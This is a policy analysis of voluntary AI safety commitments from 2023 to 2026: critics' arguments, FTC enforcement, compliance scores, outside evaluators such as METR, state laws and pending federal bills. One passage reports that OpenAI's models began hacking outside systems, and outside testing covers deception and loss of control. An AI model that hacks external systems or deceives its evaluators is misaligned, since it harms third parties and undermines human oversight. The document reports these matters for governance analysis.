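Accountable Tech replied that the country had already tried waiting to regulate social media. It said policymakers did nothing for years while the industry moved fast and regulated itself, and the public suffered as a result. The group accepted that policy would need adjusting as AI changed, but said this was no reason to delay basic rules.

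The comment also argued that AI was already causing harm. A fake video of a Chicago mayoral candidate had spread the night before the election, and a false image of an explosion at the Pentagon had briefly alarmed investors. The comment also cited more serious reports of chatbots persuading people to take their own lives. If those reports were right, lawmakers already had some of the evidence that Schwarz wanted them to wait for.

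The comparison with social media is less conclusive, because people disagree about what happened. Thierer told a House subcommittee that AI policy should build on the "winning bipartisan vision" Congress had for the internet in the 1990s. Light regulation may well have contributed both to the innovation Thierer had in mind and to the disinformation and surveillance that concern Accountable Tech.

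The comparison does show that delay can make rules harder to impose. When Accountable Tech petitioned the FTC in 2021 to ban surveillance advertising, much of the industry already depended on it, and the group was still asking for a ban two years later.

Accountable Tech did not use what may be a better reply to Schwarz. Car accidents kill a few people at a time, so governments can learn from the early ones, but a model that helped someone start a pandemic might do enormous damage the first time. The group was wary of arguments about catastrophe, however, and in its comment it listed talk of human extinction among the tactics industry leaders used to delay accountability.

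Waiting also produces useful evidence only if people collect it and agree on how to judge it. In July 2026, three years after Google helped found a forum to develop safety standards, Walker said in the Frazier and Walker interview, "We don't have consensus on what the standard should be." The speed of AI progress may explain the lack of consensus, as Walker would presumably argue. One would also expect it if companies could release their next models without first agreeing to a standard.

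### A bridge to law

In September 2023, the White House called the voluntary commitments "an important bridge to government action". On this view, companies would start testing and reporting at once, officials would learn what worked, and legislation would later make those practices compulsory. Companies already following them would have less reason to fight the law.

Critics worried that voluntary commitments would reduce the pressure to legislate. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute noticed that OpenAI always qualified its calls for regulation, for example with a threshold that excluded everything the company already sold. The institute's *What Normal Americans, Not AI Companies, Want for AI* adds that companies support some measures to head off bolder ones. West was talking about OpenAI's lobbying, but the scope clause in the White House deal similarly excluded GPT-4.

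Ee and O'Brien left open whether the deal would prove "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023), David Morar and Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute feared that toothless self-regulation would anger Congress and lead it to pass a badly designed law.

A lack of new law would not show that the voluntary AI commitments had held up legislation, because Congress clearly didn't need them as an excuse for inaction. Major privacy and competition bills had won bipartisan support in committee before the deal but never reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

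The signatories' response to a bill that required only what they had promised would be more informative. Suppose the bill made developers red-team their most powerful new models and publish the results. A company keeping its word would have little extra work. It might still dislike the paperwork, the fines or the risk of lawsuits, but if it opposed even a simple version with modest penalties, it probably valued the freedom to break the promise. Lawmakers' stated reasons would help too. They would likely have borrowed the commitments' terms for their bills if the commitments helped bring about legislation, or cited the commitments as a reason to wait if they delayed it.

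Castro and Omaar provided early evidence for the second view. Their statement urged the administration to encourage the European Union to follow its lead and avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as the AI Act. Neither spoke for a signatory, but both supported the deal and used it to argue against binding law elsewhere almost as soon as it was announced.

The White House document put little pressure on anyone. The promises were to last until regulation replaced them, but the document set no date for this and did not specify whose regulations would count.

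### Enforcement through the FTC

The eight promises included no penalty for breaking them, but breaking one might still be illegal. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the FTC could enforce them under its power to stop deceptive practices. State authorities have almost identical powers.

To prove deception, the FTC would have to establish three things, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' comments to the agency. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead people, it must be misleading from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or uses.

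A statement would be easy to find, since senior figures from all seven companies affirmed the promises at the White House and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprinted the whole list on the company's site. Vague wording would not be a complete defence because, as Kelley Drye explains, the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer. Materiality would be harder to show. Someone choosing a chatbot might care whether experts had tested it for dangers, but probably not whether its developer had joined an industry forum.

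| Promise | Clearest breach | Prospects for a deception case |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Releasing a model in scope with no outside testing | Good |
| Public reports | Releasing a major model in scope with no report | Good |
| Protecting model weights | Giving access to staff who don't need it | Fair, but outsiders would rarely find out |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Having no bounty, contest or prize | Fair, but few consumers would care |
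| Watermarks | Failing to use a system the company has built | Weak, because building one has no deadline |
| Sharing information | Joining no forum | Weak, because few consumers would care |
| Research on societal risks | None obvious | Very weak |
| Beneficial uses | None obvious | Very weak |

Kelley Drye also identifies testing and public reporting as promises the FTC could act on. But the agency would first have to prove that a model was "overall more powerful" than the frontier, which a company could dispute at length. The watermarking promise is weaker than it looks, because it covers only systems released after the company has developed its watermark. A company could take years to develop one without clearly breaking its promise.

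A case against Google shows the reach and limits of this power. In 2011 Google settled charges that it had broken privacy promises when it launched Buzz, a social network. The settlement barred it from misrepresenting how much control users had over their data. The following year, the FTC alleged that Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its tracking cookies, but had bypassed those settings. The complaint also cited Google's membership of an advertising group whose voluntary code required members to disclose how they collected data. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting a violation.

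So a company's claim to follow a voluntary code can become part of a federal case. But JD Supra's *Google Settles Further Privacy Claims* explains that the charge about the code depended on the earlier settlement, and the penalty was for violating that settlement. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. An AI developer that broke a White House commitment would probably face an order to change its conduct, and a fine only if it violated that order.

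The FTC must also be willing to bring the case. Kelley Drye predicted in 2023 that it probably would, but the agency appears to have taken no action over the eight promises. The Trump administration later told the agency to review its past orders and change any that unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

The FTC is still interested in what AI companies tell the public. In 2026 it proposed a policy under which secretly training a model to distort its answers could count as deception. The proposal relies partly on implicit promises of accuracy, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). ICLE objected that the major developers expressly warn users about errors, and that punishing a chatbot's opinions could violate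 the First Amendment. A written promise to test a model would raise neither problem, so if the FTC can act on implied promises, it has little excuse for ignoring signed commitments.

### Making the promises checkable

Some critics wanted to improve the commitments while lawmakers worked on something stronger. Morar and Trivedi credited the companies with "reasonably detailed statements of intent" but asked for target dates, interim reports and independent audits. They also wanted civil society groups to help set the standards and the consequences for missing them. Under the White House text, companies would consult such groups on safety standards only "as appropriate". Morar and Trivedi said none of this could replace legislation.

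Ee and O'Brien identified more specific gaps. The commitments did not specify whether outside experts would test the final version of a model or an earlier one that might change before release. They gave no guidance on when a company should let anyone download its model weights, a question on which Meta and most of the other signatories disagreed. The watermarking promise did not cover text, so it would do nothing about written disinformation.

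Accountable Tech had itself asked for independent audits and could have accepted nearly all of these changes. It is less clear why a company would agree to them. A promise to "develop robust mechanisms" carries little legal risk, but if a company promises to publish an outside audit by 1 March and misses the deadline, the FTC has an obvious case against it. Stronger FTC enforcement of precise promises therefore gives a company's lawyers more reason to keep its commitments vague.

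Governments can change that calculation by offering something in return. Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that meet approved safety standards. A developer could still refuse to sign up, but it would lose government business, and officials would have a reason to check whether those that signed had kept their commitments.

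## What the companies and lawmakers did afterwards

The White House created no way to check whether companies kept the eight promises. Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provided the fullest check, scoring all 16 signatories on what they had made public by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

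### Scoring the promises

The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the deal. The seventh promise, on research into societal risks, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. OpenAI had public evidence for the last three but not the first, so it scored 75 percent on that promise. Overall, it met 25 of the 30.

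Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, a low rate for yes-or-no questions. The team attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments and uneven company documents.

| Promise | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | 92% | 1 |
| Public reports | 64% | 0 |
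| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Beneficial uses | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The paper gives two different averages for protecting model weights, both lower than for any other area. Its abstract reports 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero, but its detailed scores give Palantir full marks instead of zero, which raises the average to 23 percent.

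The watermarking score is inflated because companies that made no audio or visual models automatically got full marks. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. But the eight companies that made such models still averaged 84 percent, so this was probably the promise that companies kept best. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had public evidence of red-teaming for all the dangers listed in the deal.

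A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Adobe, for example, said it had red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but scored zero because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, since the details could help a thief.

The promise of public reports is different, because a company that publishes nothing has broken it. OpenAI scored zero for reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses, both of which the deal asked for. Even this doesn't prove a breach, since the scope clause may not have covered every flagship model the researchers scored.

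The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents and gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct undercut it. For example, Meta received its point for child protection because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

It is harder still to tell whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but a company selling a model would do that anyway. Measuring the promises' effect would require scores from before July 2023 or a comparison with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they had done to keep it and whether they had changed their conduct.

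The study therefore gives much stronger support to Accountable Tech's complaint that outsiders couldn't check the promises than to its prediction that companies would break them. Some companies also claimed more credit than the evidence justified. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty as proof that it rewarded people for finding flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

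### What the Frontier Model Forum did

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024 took the top six places, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten. Supporters of voluntary approaches can fairly point out that members of the industry's own safety body showed the most evidence of keeping their promises.

But the Forum may have contributed little to its members' higher scores. It admitted only developers of frontier models that showed a strong commitment to safety, so its members would probably have scored well anyway. Four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) were also much richer than most of the ten companies outside it. The scoring gave members a small advantage, because Amazon and Anthropic each received two points for belonging to the Forum. If all six members did, that would account for about seven points of the 34-point gap.

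When the companies signed doesn't settle the question either. All six members signed in July 2023, but so did Inflection, the only other company in that first group, and it scored 37 percent. This suggests that signing early was not enough for a high score, but Inflection was also far smaller. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum only in May 2024, so scoring them before and after that date would be a better test.

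By 2026 the Frontier Model Forum described its work as identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing safety science, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. It concentrated on severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It had also published technical reports on how companies could implement their safety frameworks. Wang and colleagues thought these reports were partly meant to help members keep voluntary commitments.

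The Forum had widened its definition of a frontier model to include any model that outperformed everything that had been in wide use for at least a year, so a company could be several months behind the leader and still join. Member companies paid for the Forum and supplied its operating board. The Forum said it did no lobbying, which partly addresses the suspicion at its launch, but members could still lobby for themselves. None of its three tasks involved checking whether members kept their promises or punishing those that didn't.

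### Testing and reporting after 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic continued to let outsiders test their models. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 for risks including deception, offensive hacking and help with laboratory work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, lists its assessments in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It worked with OpenAI on GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and with Anthropic on Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. It reported on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement.

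This record runs to September 2026, so it is reasonable evidence that the testing promise outlasted the administration that negotiated it. But these two companies already had the best scores, so we can't infer from their record what the other 14 did.

Disclosure remained weak on subjects that the promises had left out. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquired its training data. OpenAI had said that o3 and o4-mini were trained on public information, data from partners, and material from users and contractors, which could describe almost any model. Accountable Tech's proposed datasheets would have covered how the data was acquired.

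### From Congress to the states

Accountable Tech lost patience with Congress in May 2024, when Senator Schumer followed his closed-door forums with a roadmap for AI policy. In a statement from Accountable Tech (2024), Gill called the forums "a dream scenario for the tech industry" and said the industry had played an outsized role in writing the roadmap and delaying legislation. She found the roadmap concrete on industry's priorities but vague on inequality, elections and energy use. Gill gave no evidence that Congress would have moved faster without the industry's influence, and Congress's record on privacy and competition bills suggests it might not have.

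By 2025 the group was looking more to the states for regulation. That June it backed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state legislature had just passed. Accountable Tech (2025) said the bill would require the largest developers to plan against disasters such as bioweapons and automated crime, publish safety reports, and report incidents. Gill said such standards were "commonplace in other industries".

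The bill required much less of companies than the Zero Trust framework did. Developers would have to have safety plans, but they would still write their own. The bill also dealt mainly with catastrophic risks, although in 2023 Accountable Tech had listed talk of human extinction among the industry's delaying tactics. The group seems to have decided that a modest law was worth having, even one aimed at dangers it had not emphasised.

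Congress was then considering a ban on state AI laws. The ban would originally have lasted ten years, but senators cut it to five and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal funding, according to The Markup (2025). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) notes that Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had reportedly reached a compromise on the ban the day before, became a lead sponsor of the amendment to remove it.

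In one of Accountable Tech's last statements before it wound down, Gill said the ban would have given technology giants a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Accountable Tech, 2025). The group had joined dozens of others in organising thousands of calls and messages to senators. Its concern followed from its view of the 2023 deal, because Congress had passed no general AI safety law, and if states couldn't pass their own, the companies' promises would have remained the main constraint on much of what they did.

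That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the legislature's text of the RAISE Act with wording that almost copied SB 53, California's new AI safety law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The same day, President Trump signed an order that discouraged state AI rules and called for a federal law to override them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Hochul signed the revised act into law eight days later.

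The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) presents the result as a victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the industry, was also pleased, because the law's alignment with California's would give companies clearer expectations across state lines. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that the industry had failed to get as many as 15 days to report incidents, but had narrowed the law to more serious conduct.

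New York also provides some evidence on whether voluntary promises lead to law. In August 2025 the RAISE Act's sponsors pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's AI code of practice. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025) treats this as proof that the act was feasible. The sponsors were using a voluntary commitment to argue for a legal requirement, much as supporters of the White House deal had hoped. But the European code accompanied a binding law, and the sponsors were not citing the 2023 White House promises.

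### The 2026 accord and outside assessors

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" was Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

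The accord went further than the 2023 deal in one important way, by calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. This was closer to the independent audits that Accountable Tech had asked for. But in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objected that companies could still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could presumably satisfy the accord with an audit limited to what it was willing to show.

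Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the company's own checks had found a problem and its leaders had not acted on it, which is a more serious failure than not testing.

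In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR, an outside evaluator, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto METR's reports. The company said evaluators should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

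On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose the existence of the redactions and describe the important ones in general terms.

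Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason, but a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors. Readers couldn't judge the evidence themselves and had to trust METR. This was still much better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR had seen the evidence and had no product to sell.

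Companies already had control over disclosure in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which developers shared their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information METR could release. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations could publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI could redact confidential information and ask for delays.

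By the Zero Trust framework's definitions, METR is closer to a third-party auditor than to a hired contractor. But the framework called for audits to be required by law, with full access and published results. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the assessors access voluntarily, and could presumably refuse it in future if the findings became too embarrassing.

### A voluntary framework with penalties

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to advanced models before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from an existing or new statute.

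Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

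In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner called the arrangement "voluntary" in name only, because other developers had seen what happened to Anthropic. In October, he pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

Unlike the 2023 commitments, which were public and carried no penalty of their own, the framework was secret, and a company that refused to cooperate had reason to fear losing the right to sell its best model. The framework complicates Accountable Tech's argument that nobody can properly enforce a scheme based on voluntary compliance, because a government can do so quite effectively if it has other powers over the companies and is willing to use them.

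Accountable Tech would hardly have seen this as a success. The government made companies wait for approval, as the Zero Trust framework had seemed to recommend, but nobody had published the standard, so companies could not prove their models were safe enough. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Conner warned that a president could use it to punish enemies or favour friends, though he accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate.

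### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would give the government such powers openly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so New York could keep the RAISE Act.

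The proposals differ on who must prove what. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which comes closest to the burden of proof Accountable Tech wanted. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Those evaluators would have a legal right to be there, unlike METR's team at Anthropic.

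None of the three had become law by 4 December. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not start for another 18 months.
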